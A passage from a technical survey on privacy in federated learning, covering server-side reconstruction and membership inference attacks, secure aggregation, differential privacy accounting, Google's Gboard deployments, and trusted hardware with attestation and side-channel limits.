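Attacks that reconstruct a client's best model work better when the global model changes a lot, because each new model gives the server new information. Separating masked sums, by contrast, works better when the model and the updates stay the same, as they nearly do late in training, though updates from that stage usually reveal less about individual records.

Gradients shrink as the model fits its data better. In a classifier, a record's effect on the final layer depends on the gap between the predicted probability and the right answer. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.5, the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and the record contributes about a fiftieth as much. In *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) attribute the weakness of attacks late in training to this decay. They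 found that reconstruction became harder after only a few local steps, which agrees with the results of Du and colleagues.

The decline is an average over records. Records that a trained model still predicts badly keep large gradients, and these are likely to be the unusual ones. As the ordinary records contribute less to the update, they also mask the unusual ones less, which fits Garov and colleagues' finding that one record can dominate the gradient after overfitting.

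The server can also improve a reconstruction by repeating it over several rounds. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, attacked federated models that predict where a person will go next. Because people move continuously, the attack starts each round's search from the location it recovered in the previous round. It moves any guess that falls off the road network to the nearest road. Since the phone trains on the same location in several rounds, the attack averages its estimates of that location. On one real-world dataset, 65% of its reconstructions succeeded, compared with 43% for the best of five older attacks. The error grew as the global model converged, so the early rounds are the most useful to the server.

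Wei's and Zheng's groups both propose adding more noise in the early rounds and less later on. This matches the noise to the attacks they tested, but a guarantee also has to cover attacks that combine information from early and late rounds.

An honest-but-curious server must choose between early updates, which reveal more but change quickly, and late updates, which are stable but reveal less. A malicious server avoids this choice by sending the same early model repeatedly.

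### Membership inference with a series of models

Even with secure aggregation, the server has the global model from every round, not just the final one. This gives it an extra way to infer whether a person's record was in the training data.

Suppose the server's operator has a copy of a patient's record and wants to know whether a particular hospital trained on it. The operator can measure each global model's loss on that record. The loss might fall from 0.90 to 0.70 in a round when the hospital takes part, rise to 0.78 in a round when it doesn't, and fall to 0.62 when it returns. If the loss on similar records from outside the federation doesn't show the same pattern, the operator has evidence that the hospital trained on the patient's record. One round would provide little evidence, because many other records also change the model, but the evidence accumulates over 100 rounds. The operator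 also has the finished model, and so has at least as much information as someone who has only that model.

A malicious server can make membership inference easier by altering the model. Wei and colleagues describe an attack that deliberately increases the model's loss on the target record. If the record is in the client's data, local training then reduces that loss much more sharply than if the record were absent. They report that known countermeasures may lower the success of membership inference by only 20% to 30%, and that none eliminates the threat.

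### Keeping clients in fixed groups

So and colleagues also designed a way to stop the server from separating sums. It divides the clients into permanent groups of $T$, and either all or none of a group's members take part in a round. With eight clients in groups of two and cohorts of four, the server can choose any two of the four groups, which gives six possible cohorts. Because the members' updates always appear together, the server can never isolate less than the sum of one group, regardless of how many rounds it observes, what calculation it uses, or whether the updates change over time. So and colleagues proved that, for cohorts of up to half the clients, any selection rule that meets their strict definition of privacy must have this structure.

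The drawback is that absent clients leave groups incomplete. If each client is unavailable 10% of the time, a group of three is complete in 73% of rounds, a group of six in 53%, and a group of 12 in 28%. To measure the effect on accuracy, So and colleagues trained a small network on colour photographs with 120 clients and cohorts of 12, in which clients dropped out between 10% and 50% of the time. The table compares clients that held similar mixtures of photographs with clients that each held mostly one kind.

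| Selection | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.6% | 45.2% |
| Groups of 3 | 64.8% | 47.2% |
| Groups of 4 | 65.0% | 47.0% |
| Groups of 6 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| Groups of 12 | 55.7% | 37.7% |

Small groups did not reduce accuracy here. On the different data they did slightly better than random selection, partly because the method also balances how often each client takes part. Random selection that favoured clients with fewer past rounds did best there, at 47.9%. Making each cohort a single permanent group of 12 lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points in both cases.

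The protection is weaker than the cohort size suggests, because with groups of six the server may learn the sum of six updates rather than 12, and it can learn the same group's sum repeatedly. In least squares, the server can then treat the group as one large client and find the group's best model in $d+1$ rounds. The guarantee also assumes that the server follows the protocol. A server that controls five members of a group can subtract their updates from the sum to get the sixth.

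### Proofs for many rounds

Several protocols published since 2025 have security proofs that cover many rounds, but most of these proofs concern the cryptographic messages, not what the sums reveal together. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) uses fresh random numbers in each round, so the messages from one round don't help decode those from another. It concludes that the servers "learn nothing beyond the aggregated result in each round". That guarantee also holds in the three-client example above, where the server recovered the clients' updates from the aggregated results alone.

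*Quantum ring all-reduce* (2026), which describes a protocol for computing sums with quantum communication, proves that a group of conspiring participants learns no more from many rounds than it could from its own inputs and the sequence of sums. The proof does not cover what the sequence itself reveals.

*Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation via Code-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) lets clients reuse the same keys for many rounds, which saves work, but only if the set of clients never changes, as in many cross-silo federations. A fixed set is also a defence, because it gives the server no differences between cohorts to exploit.

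*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a protocol that shows the server the sum for a parameter only if enough clients have a nonzero update there. This prevents a single client's value from appearing alone in the sum. But the protocol also reveals which parameters each client changed, and an earlier attack used such information to reconstruct clients' data over many rounds. The paper calls that attack unrealistic for its setting because the server would have to send an unchanged model to the same client for hundreds of rounds, while the protocol assumes that clients are chosen at random each round. That objection is reasonable for phones under an honest server, but much less so when the clients are a dozen hospitals or the server chooses which clients take part.

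The most direct solution is to keep the sums from the server. In *EIFL* (2026), the server combines the masked updates, but the clients complete the calculation and only they learn the result. The server therefore can't compare the sums unless it also controls a client. This method scales poorly to large federations because the server's traffic grows roughly with the number of parameters times the square of the number of clients. For a model with a million parameters, that is on the order of 144 million numbers per round with 12 hospitals and a trillion with 1,000 phones.

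## Adding differential privacy to federated training

Secure aggregation does not limit how much the sums it releases can reveal about one person. Differential privacy sets a limit by clipping each client's update and adding noise.

### Clipping and noise

Each client measures the length of its update $\Delta$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and shrinks the update if it is longer than a fixed size $C$:

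$$\Delta'=\Delta\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|\Delta\|}\right).$$

Gaussian noise with standard deviation $zC$ is then added to every entry of the sum of these clipped updates, where $z$ is the *noise multiplier*. *DP-LAC* (2026), a paper on tuning language models this way, calls FedAvg with this clipping and noise the de facto algorithm for private federated learning.

In the heart-rate example, the phone with a reading of 93 sent +2.3, and the faulty sensor that recorded 930 would have sent +86. With a clipping size of 2, both send +2, while a phone with a reading of 60 still sends −1.0. Any one phone changes the total by at most 2. If $z=5$, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, which easily hides that change. With 6,500 phones, the noise causes an error of only about 0.0015 in the average. The model still loses some accuracy because clipping reduces the influence of people with unusual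 readings.

The amount of noise depends on the clipping size, not the number of clients, so it has less effect on the average when the cohort is larger. Google tested this on its keyboard models in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. A cohort of 500 with a noise multiplier of 0.54 and a cohort of 6,500 with a multiplier of 7 produced models of similar quality. Under the accounting below, each phone's privacy loss per round is about 170 times smaller in the second setting.

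Clipping the finished update also means the number of local training steps doesn't affect the guarantee for the client as a whole. A phone can take one step or 240, and its contribution still has length at most $C$.

### Counting the loss over rounds

Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, introduced the measure that most federated systems now use to add up privacy loss, zero-concentrated differential privacy or zCDP. It describes the loss by one number, $\rho$. If a person can change a total by at most $C$ and the noise has standard deviation $zC$, then

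$$\rho=\frac{C^2}{2(zC)^2}=\frac{1}{2z^2}.$$

Over several rounds with fresh noise, the values of $\rho$ simply add. A phone that takes part in eight rounds with $z=5$ has

$$\rho=\frac{8}{2\times25}=0.16 .$$

Rounds that the phone sits out cost it nothing, because they use only other people's data and models that already carry noise. To convert $\rho$ into the more familiar epsilon, one picks a delta and uses

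$$\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\,\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

With $\delta=10^{-10}$, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 23, so epsilon is $0.16+2\sqrt{0.16\times23}$, or about 4.0. Since $e^4$ is about 55, an observer's odds that the phone took part can rise by a factor of at most about 55, ignoring delta.

Converting each round's $\rho$ to epsilon before adding gives about 1.4 per round, or 11 over eight rounds. Adding the $\rho$ values first and converting once gives 4. Epsilon then grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, because random privacy losses in different rounds partly cancel.

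A hospital that joins all 100 rounds of a federation gets a much weaker privacy guarantee than the phone. At the same noise level, its $\rho$ is 2 and its epsilon is about 15.6. Reducing epsilon to 4 would require a noise multiplier of almost 18.

These figures are based on comparing the case where the client took part with the case where it sent nothing. If the comparison is between two different datasets on the same phone, the total can change by up to $2C$ instead of $C$, and epsilon roughly doubles.

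### Who adds the noise

The privacy calculation is the same no matter who adds the noise, but the guarantee covers only observers who see the total after the noise is added.

In *central* differential privacy, the server adds the noise, so the 0.16 in the example applies to people who download the model but not to the server.

In *local* differential privacy, each client adds noise to its own update before sending it. The noise from $n$ clients partly cancels, but the total still carries $\sqrt n$ times as much noise as in the central case. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (2011) proved that, even for counting how many people answered yes, any local protocol with a fixed number of rounds has an error that grows with about the square root of the number of people. In the central model, the error on the same count stays constant however many people there are, as *Infinitely Divisible Noise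 in the Low Privacy Regime* (2021) points out.

In *distributed* differential privacy, each client adds a small share of noise, and secure aggregation's masks hide everything except the total. If each of $n$ clients adds noise with $1/\sqrt n$ of the required standard deviation, the total has the required amount. The table shows the three options for a cohort of 6,500 and $z=5$, with noise in multiples of the clipping size.

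| Model | Noise each client adds | Noise in the total | Does the guarantee cover the server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | None | 5 | No |
| Local | 5 | 403 | Yes |
| Distributed | 0.062 | 5 | Yes, if the masking holds and enough clients add their shares |

One phone's share of the noise gives almost no protection by itself. If the server stripped the masks from one phone's update, that phone's $\rho$ for the round would be 130 instead of 0.02. The guarantee also now holds only against observers who can't break the cryptography.

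The guarantee also depends on the other clients. If a server controls 333 of 1,000 clients and those clients leave out their shares of the noise, the remaining noise has two thirds of the planned variance, and epsilon in the eight-round example rises from 4.0 to about 4.9. Designers can compensate by having every client add a little extra noise, but no reasonable amount is enough if the server invents 999 of the 1,000 clients.

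Secure aggregation works with whole numbers, so the noise must also be whole numbers, and the sum of the clients' noise must follow a known distribution. *The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu, 2021) uses the difference between two independent Poisson random variables as noise. The sum of many such differences follows the same type of distribution, and the method matches the accuracy of Gaussian noise.

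*Local Differential Privacy with Correlated Noise Achieves Central-DP Optimal Cost* (Pathegama, Avasarala et al., 2026) shows that adding noise locally causes more error than adding it centrally because each client draws its noise independently. If clients secretly coordinate their noise so that most of it cancels in the sum, the error can come arbitrarily close to the central optimum. Each client's privacy guarantee holds even if the server learns every other client's data and noise. The paper leaves open how to generate the coordinated noise without the server learning it.

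### Why random selection of phones is hard to enforce

A well-known way to get more privacy from the same noise is to pick the cohort at random and keep the choice secret, so that an observer can't tell whether a particular phone was in the round. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) state in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* that the noise can then shrink roughly in proportion to the fraction of people chosen. A round with one phone in ten could use about a tenth of the noise.

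The proof requires every phone to have exactly the stated chance of selection, which doesn't hold in practice because the number of available phones rises and falls through the day. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) describes a round that needs 1,000 phones when only 1,000 are available. The server can include all of them, which makes the selection no longer random, or it can stop training and wait.

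A guarantee against the server can't rely on random selection to hide who took part, because the server normally selects the cohort and relays its messages.

### Noise that later rounds take back

Kairouz and colleagues introduced DP-FTRL, an algorithm that does not need random selection. FTRL stands for "follow the regularised leader", an older optimisation method. The current model is roughly the starting model plus the sum of all updates so far, so an error in one round's update does little harm if a later round cancels it. The noise therefore needs to be small in the running total but can be large in each round.

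The original version groups rounds into blocks. Over four rounds, the server draws one piece of noise for each round and one each for rounds 1–2, rounds 3–4 and rounds 1–4. After round 3, it publishes the total for rounds 1–3 with two pieces of noise, the one for rounds 1–2 and the one for round 3. After round 4, it publishes the total for rounds 1–4 with only the piece for that block, in effect subtracting the noise it added in earlier rounds.

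If a phone takes part once and every round adds fresh noise of size $\sigma$, the running total after 1,024 rounds has noise of size $32\sigma$. With blocks, the phone's update falls in 11 blocks of different lengths, so each block needs about 3.3 times as much noise to give the same $\rho$. But no running total uses more than ten blocks, so its noise never exceeds about $10.5\sigma$. In the early rounds, the running total is noisier than it would be with fresh noise.

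Newer versions choose the pattern of cancellation by optimisation. Put the clients' summed updates for each round in the rows of a table $X$, and let $A$ be the table of ones and zeros that turns them into running totals. The server splits $A$ into a product $BC$ (here $C$ is a matrix, not the clipping size) and publishes

$$B(CX+Z)=AX+BZ,$$

where $Z$ is fresh random noise. If $C$ changes nothing and $B=A$, this is ordinary noise in every round. Other splits give less noise in the running totals for the same privacy, and this version is called matrix-factorisation DP-FTRL.

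DP-FTRL replaces secret random selection with a limit on how often each phone takes part, which the phone can enforce itself by remembering when it last contributed. The privacy accounting is harder because one update affects many noisy totals and a returning phone may fall in the same block twice. Kairouz and colleagues missed this in the first published version and later corrected the theorem and some of their experiments. The simple formula for fresh noise doesn't apply. For one Gboard model with a noise multiplier of 7 and at most eight participations, $\rho$ was 1.86, but that formula would have given 0.08.

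DP-FTRL is also hard to run without trusting the server, because the server has to store noise from earlier rounds and subtract it later. Phones can't easily do this instead, since a phone that added noise in round 10 may not be available in round 50 to subtract it. Daly and colleagues cited this in 2024 as one reason distributed systems still produced noticeably worse models than central ones.

Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou (2024), in *DMM*, closed much of that gap in experiments. The clients in each round split their updates and noise into secret shares and pass them to the next round's clients, who can combine the shares without learning what they contain. The server receives only totals that already include the cancelling noise. At predicting the next word in programming forum posts, the model was five to six percentage points more accurate than with the best earlier distributed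 method, and about as accurate as with central noise. With 64 clients per round, each client sent about 25 megabytes in the lower-communication version, compared with 16 for ordinary secure aggregation. The version with the best noise pattern needed 4.7 gigabytes, too much for phones. The proof also requires that dropouts and dishonest clients together make up less than half of each cohort. *Secure Stateful Aggregation* (2024) proposes another protocol for the same purpose, and notes that the industrial deployments of DP-FTRL had all relied on a trusted server.

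### What Google deployed

The first was a next-word model for Spanish typists, announced in 2022. Training took 2,000 rounds over six days with 6,500 phones per round, and no phone could take part more than once in 24 hours. McMahan and Thakurta reported a $\rho$ of 0.81, which is an epsilon of 8.9 at a delta of $10^{-10}$ by an exact calculation. (The conversion formula above is slightly pessimistic and gives 9.4.)

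*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than thirty such models by February 2024, with epsilons from 0.994 to 13.69, all at a delta of $10^{-10}$. The spread comes largely from how many phones were available and how long each had to wait between contributions. The next-word models in the 2023 Gboard paper illustrate this, and all of them used a noise multiplier of 7 and at least 6,500 phones per round.

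| Country | Estimated phones | Rounds | Minimum wait | Most rounds one phone joined | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.83 million | 530 | 48 hours | 8 | 1.86 |
| United States | 13 million | 2,800 | 48 hours | 7 | 1.31 |
| Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 144 hours | 3 | 0.45 |
| Spain | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 144 hours | 3 | 0.35 |

Portugal had so few phones that the same phone could take part again after 54 rounds. Google later reached 0.994 in Brazil by using the matrix version of DP-FTRL, raising the cohort to more than 12,000 phones and letting each phone take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds.

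In live tests, the Portuguese model's predictions were right about 8% more often than those of the simpler model it replaced. The American model performed about as well as a neural network trained without noise. In 2026, Daly and colleagues reported a Gboard English model with a third of its predecessor's $\rho$ and no measurable change in how people typed.

These are central guarantees, so none of them protects against the server. According to the 2023 Gboard paper, each also covers only one training run and excludes the privacy loss from choosing settings beforehand. A phone in Portugal could have contributed both to the next-word model and to a second model that re-ranks suggestions, which had a $\rho$ of 0.99. The combined $\rho$ for the two models is 2.85, or an epsilon of about 19.

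Android's text-selection model is the exception, because its phones added the noise themselves. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes it as the first federated system with a formal guarantee against an honest-but-curious server, but reports an epsilon "in the hundreds". An epsilon of 200 allows the odds to change by a factor with 87 digits, so the guarantee puts almost no limit on what the server could learn. The system couldn't select phones at random, and it didn't use noise that cancels across rounds, so a useful epsilon would have required much more noise than the model could tolerate.

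Hartmann and Kairouz planted made-up phrases in the training data and measured how well the model memorised them. Adding even a little noise cut memorisation by more than half.

### Reading a large epsilon

Xu and Zhang describe an epsilon of 1 as strong and 10 as reasonable for machine learning. Calling 10 reasonable looks generous, since it allows the odds to change by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and an epsilon of 13.69 allows a factor of about 880,000. But the 880,000 figure is a poor guide to what usually happens, because it describes the worst outcome allowed after setting aside outcomes with a total probability of one in ten billion.

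Bun and Steinke show that, with Gaussian noise, the logarithm of the change in odds follows a normal distribution with mean $\rho$ and variance $2\rho$, so the typical loss depends on $\rho$. For the phone, with $\rho=0.16$, the odds typically change by a factor of about 1.2, even though epsilon is 4. For the Portuguese model, with $\rho=1.86$, the factor is about 6, which raises an observer's confidence from 50% to 86%.

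The best possible membership test leads to a similar conclusion. The totals with and without the phone follow two bell curves whose centres are $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations apart. When the test is set to make both kinds of error equally often, it is wrong 39% of the time at $\rho=0.16$ and 17% of the time at $\rho=1.86$. The 17% error rate shows real leakage, but far less than an epsilon of 13.69 suggests. An epsilon is even harder to interpret without its delta, because the same $\rho$ of 0.16 gives an epsilon of 4.0 at a delta of $10^{-10}$ and 2.9 at $10^{-5}$.

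All of this assumes that the person's data has the largest effect clipping allows. Most people's data has a smaller effect, which is one reason models with large epsilons often resist attacks better than their guarantees require. Aerni and colleagues found this stronger resistance in models trained with very little noise.

### What the noise does to reconstruction

Suppose a phone holds a random four-digit PIN, and an attacker tries to recover it from the noisy totals. Had the phone not taken part, the attacker would have guessed right with probability $p=1/10{,}000$. Applying the definition of differential privacy to the outputs that lead to a correct guess gives

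$$P(\text{correct guess})\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}p+\delta .$$

At an epsilon of 4, the chance of recovering the PIN is at most about 0.55%. At 13.69, the epsilon for the advertised delta, the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the formula gives no useful limit. But the same $\rho$ of 1.86 also gives an epsilon of 6.6 at a delta of 0.05, which limits the chance to about 12%, so the guarantee still rules out reliable recovery.

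Bun and Steinke's bound on information leads to the same conclusion. When everyone else's data is fixed, the outputs carry on average at most $\rho$ nats of information about one person's data (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The limit is 0.23 bits for the phone in the example and 2.7 bits for the Portuguese model, while the PIN alone contains 13.3 bits. Unlike Elkordy and colleagues' calculation of average leakage, this bound needs no assumption about how the data is distributed.

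Two and a half bits are more than enough, however, for someone who has already narrowed the possibilities to two. A clinic that knows everything in a patient's record except whether the patient has one particular diagnosis needs only one bit to find out. Moderate noise therefore protects well against recovering photographs or messages from scratch, but much less well against membership and attribute inference.

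### One phone is not always one person

The Gboard guarantees protect all the data on one device. If a family shares a tablet, that covers several people's data, but if someone types on two phones, it covers only part of theirs. Bun and Steinke proved that a guarantee of $\rho$ for one device weakens to $k^2\rho$ for a group of $k$ devices. For someone with two phones and $\rho=0.16$ on each, $\rho$ rises to 0.64 and epsilon rises from 4.0 to 8.3.

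The privacy loss bound $\rho$ grows with the square of the number of users whose data contains the same information. If twenty friends have typed a woman's new address, the bound for that address is $400\rho$, even if she took no part in the training herself.

Facts about a whole dataset are even harder to protect. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022) had ten clients train a model to recognise gender from photographs of faces, while an attacker tried to infer some other property of a client's photographs. Without noise, the attacker was right 87% of the time. The defence didn't work when each client protected its individual records, because hiding any one photograph doesn't hide a property that hundreds of them share. Noise that protected whole clients, at an epsilon of 8.1, lowered the attacker's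 accuracy only to 85%. At an epsilon of 4.7, the gender model itself was right only 57% of the time.

With four clients and an epsilon of 5.8 for each, the accuracy of a membership inference attack on small photographs fell from 75% to 52%, where guessing gives 50%. The server added the noise, so these figures describe what others could learn from its output. They would also apply to a server that saw only the noisy totals.

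### Hospitals have less room

Hiding one hospital among ten takes so much noise that the model loses too much accuracy. With $z=5$, the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of five times the clipping norm, while the sum of all ten updates has a norm of at most ten times the clipping norm across the whole model. Hospitals and banks therefore usually protect individual records or patients, so the noise has to hide one among thousands.

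Record-level protection raises a difficulty that doesn't arise with phones. If the client clips each record's gradient to $C$ and takes ten local steps, one record may contribute up to $10C$ to the update. Until recently, hospitals had to take a single step per round or stop counting one another's noise toward their privacy guarantees. Heikkilä proved that, under certain conditions, they can take many steps and still count everyone's noise. When few rounds were available, taking many steps improved accuracy by about 16 percentage points on pictures of clothing and by about 4 on both census records and small photographs. The analysis assumes a trusted way of adding up the updates, honest clients and a server that follows the protocol.

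It is still hard to choose an epsilon that gives both strong privacy and a useful model. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) found that an epsilon below 1 typically left a model for predicting heart disease no better than guessing, and settled on about 13.4. It justifies that value by saying the aim is to stop the server from reconstructing exact inputs. The value may be reasonable for that aim, but it gives little protection to a patient who wants to hide having been in the dataset at all, because it allows the odds that they were included to change by a factor of up to about 660,000.

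Several recent methods try to recover accuracy by adding noise only where it seems to matter. In *LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026), each client estimates how much private information each layer of its network holds and adds noise to selected layers based on that estimate. On small photographs, the models were on average 25% and 6% more accurate than those trained with two earlier adaptive methods at the same stated privacy budget. But the paper assumes a fully trusted server and defends against curious clients. The client sends the other layers without noise, so the server can read numbers computed directly from the client's data. Noise added by the client protects against the server only if it covers everything the client sends.

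## Proving to outsiders what the server does

The noise schemes that preserve the most model accuracy run on the server, so for years a Gboard model's published epsilon held only if Google added the noise it described. Sun and Sun acknowledged this in 2024 for one of Gboard's methods of finding new words. Secure aggregation hid who had typed each word, but the server could still read the words, including rare ones, before adding the noise.

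A company has a reason to add less noise than it promises, because noise makes models worse. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that one component of Apple's differential privacy software ran with the protection switched off. Testing the finished model can't show whether the company added the promised noise. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a training program that works as it should unless a hidden trigger is activated, in which case it outputs its training data. An auditor who never activates the trigger sees nothing wrong, so outsiders need evidence about the program that ran.

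### Sealed hardware, signed reports and public logs

Some server processors can run a *trusted execution environment* (TEE). Google's system uses both AMD's version, SEV-SNP, and Intel's, TDX. Both encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine, so the administrator of the physical computer can start and stop the virtual machine but can't read its data or change its code.

This helps a phone only if the phone can tell that it is dealing with such a machine, and *remote attestation* provides the evidence. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the first software it loads. Each layer of software then fingerprints the next, up to the application. The processor signs a report with a key unique to that chip and certified by the manufacturer. The evidence also covers a public encryption key. If the signatures are valid, only the program with that fingerprint, running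 in sealed memory, should hold the matching private key.

A fingerprint is useful only if someone can find the code behind it. Google publishes the source code with build instructions, and anyone who follows them should get an identical binary and therefore the same fingerprint.

The operator could still show reviewers a harmless program and give some phones a different one. A *transparency log* is a public list that an operator can add to but can't delete from or alter without others noticing. Google uses a log called Rekor, run by an independent non-profit, and its phones require signed proof that an entry is in the log before they accept it. An early version of the design had no log. Each phone recorded what it had accepted, so a researcher who wanted the complete list might have had to examine every phone, according to *Confidential Federated Computations*. With the log, a researcher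 can read the list without owning a phone.

### Following one upload

In the Gboard system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, a phone uploads typed text for Google to train a next-word model on, instead of training on the text locally. Before uploading, the phone downloads a public encryption key and an *access policy*, which lists every program that may ever process the upload. The policy contains the training program's full Python code and the fingerprints of the software that will run it.

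The phone checks that the public key comes from a *key service* whose software is in the log, and that the policy is in the log too. It then encrypts the text, ties it to the policy and uploads it to ordinary storage. After that, the phone can go offline.

The key service is itself a program running in a group of sealed machines, and it holds the decryption keys. When Google starts training, another sealed machine requests the keys and presents its own attestation report. The key service releases them only if the report matches the policy attached to the data. The phone therefore only has to verify the key service, which verifies the other programs.

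Inside the sealed machine, the training program decrypts the text, computes and clips the gradients, and adds noise with DP-FTRL. It can also cap the privacy loss. The paper's example policy sets a maximum $\rho$ of 0.58, and the program stops with an error if the calculated loss is higher.

An operator who could crash the machine and repeat a round would get the same total with different noise, and could average the noise away. The key service prevents this by keeping a record of each program's progress. A sealed machine can release a result only if it updates that record in the same step. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that saves its progress in encrypted form after every round and releases a model every tenth round. If it fails during round 206, it may resume from the end of any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier, because that would release the model from round 200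 a second time. The key service stores this record with the decryption keys, so an operator who wipes the record also loses the keys.

Fake clients are less dangerous here than under secure aggregation. The program adds enough noise to hide any one client's largest possible contribution, without relying on other clients to add any of it. Even if 6,499 of the 6,500 uploads in a round were fake, the one real upload would have the same protection.

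### Data that leaves the device

In the new system, encrypted training data leaves the phone, and its protection depends on what a sealed server program can do with it. If the sealing fails, the operator gets the text itself, as Kairouz and colleagues warned in 2019.

Daly and colleagues had prepared the ground in 2024 with their definition based on privacy properties. Alongside it, they compared past practice with a goal for 2025 and after. The rows that concern the server come to this:

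| | 2017–2020 | 2021–2024 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the server can see | Individual updates, which it should combine at once | Often only sums, thanks to secure aggregation or trusted hardware | Results of approved programs, wherever the data is |
| Formal anonymisation | None | Useful against outsiders if the server is honest; weaker models if phones add the noise | As accurate as server noise, and valid against a malicious server |
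| Checking by outsiders | Possible but difficult for code on the phone | The same | Phones verify what the server does |

A researcher with one phone could check the old rule, that raw data stays on the phone, more easily than the goal in the last column. But the goal limits what the server can infer, which the old rule never did. The goal also included letting people choose which training runs their data joins, but the 2026 paper mentions only an option to opt out of training, which already existed.

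### What Google gained

Collecting the data before training brought in more people. Google trained a Japanese language model with both the old and new systems, for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 contributions per round. The old system took 38 days and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received any work and 6.5 million never finished the work they received. The new system gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Those six days don't include the training that followed, so they aren't directly comparable to the old system's 38.

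The program could also control when it used each upload. For an English model, Google collected 11.8 million uploads. At 6,500 per round, one pass through them takes about 1,800 rounds, so no upload was used more than three times in 5,000 rounds. In the old system, a phone could join up to eight times in 5,000 rounds, with as few as 561 rounds in between. Because each person's data was used less often, the new system could reach a $\rho$ of 0.232 with a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old one would have required 9.54 for the same $\rho$.

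Google then tested English models on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The best model from the new system had a $\rho$ of 0.215, against 0.641 for the model already in use, after adjusting for a difference in the noise method. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed the keyboard's words were about the same for both models. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

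At a delta of $10^{-10}$, those values of $\rho$ correspond to epsilons of about 4.7 and 8.3. The best possible membership test, set to make false positives and false negatives equally often, would be wrong at least 37% of the time against the new model and 29% against the old one. That difference is modest. The larger change is that the 0.215 guarantee also holds against Google, if the hardware works as its makers intend, while the 0.641 guarantee held only against people who received the model.

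The gain in $\rho$ came from scheduling, which any server that stored the whole dataset could do just as well. Sealing the data did not add to this gain, but it makes storing the data defensible. Google tried only one configuration per model, so better settings may exist.

So far the system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters, which is very small for a language model in 2026. Larger models would need graphics processors (GPUs), and Ge and colleagues write that only the newest platforms support sealed computation across CPUs and GPUs. Nvidia's H100 has to pass encrypted data between the two, which slows training considerably, and the older A100 doesn't support sealed computation.

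### What the operator can still observe

Encrypting a program's memory hides the contents but not the pattern of use. An administrator controls the software that allocates memory, and can use it to detect which 4-kilobyte page a program touches. Watching the processor's cache narrows this to a 64-byte piece. AMD, Intel and ARM all exclude these leaks, called *side channels*, from what they promise to prevent, and leave the problem to whoever writes the program.

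*SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) examines the program that Gboard used in sealed hardware to find common new words. The program counts how often each word occurs, adds noise to the counts and releases only those above a threshold. The paper illustrates the weakness with web addresses. Suppose the operator wants to know whether a person visited site A or site B, and adds 99 fake uploads that all contain A. The table of counts then has one entry if the person's upload contains A and two if it contains B, and the program runs its noise-adding loop once per entry.

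On a simplified version of the program, a basic classifier used the memory pattern to tell the two cases apart every time. Changing one upload also changed how long Google's own code took to run.

The program added the right noise, but only to the counts. The differential privacy proof covers an observer who sees only the released table, but the operator also saw how the program used memory. Zhang and colleagues suggested adding a random number of dummy entries, about 200 on average for an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of $10^{-9}$. This hid the number of loops but not which pages the program accessed while counting, and a classifier that used that information got past the defence.

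Zhang and colleagues tested counting, not model training, but a keyboard model may have a similar weakness. Such a model usually looks up a row in a table for each word it reads, so the rows it accesses could reveal the words. Programmers can write code that accesses the same memory whatever the data, but it runs somewhat slower. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) investigated comparable problems in Intel's hardware in *TDXRay*. They note that most deployments leave side channels out of their threat model, and Google's is one of them. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, say that the key service doesn't prevent such leakage.

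Google's researchers expect more discoveries of this kind. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system that runs secure aggregation inside the sealed machine. The server adds up the phones' encrypted values without decrypting them, and a small committee of phones helps decrypt only the noisy total. A side channel would reveal little, because individual values never appear in readable form. The method handles sums, but Gboard's training program has to read each person's text to compute a gradient, so the method doesn't protect that text yet.

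### Forged reports and chip makers

A side channel leaks data from an honest program. A forged attestation report would let the operator run a different program altogether.

Each AMD chip derives the key that signs its reports by repeatedly hashing a root secret stored in the chip, with fewer repetitions for newer firmware. Reversing a hash is infeasible, so someone who steals the key for an old version can't work out the key for a newer one. The scheme fails if anyone obtains the root secret.

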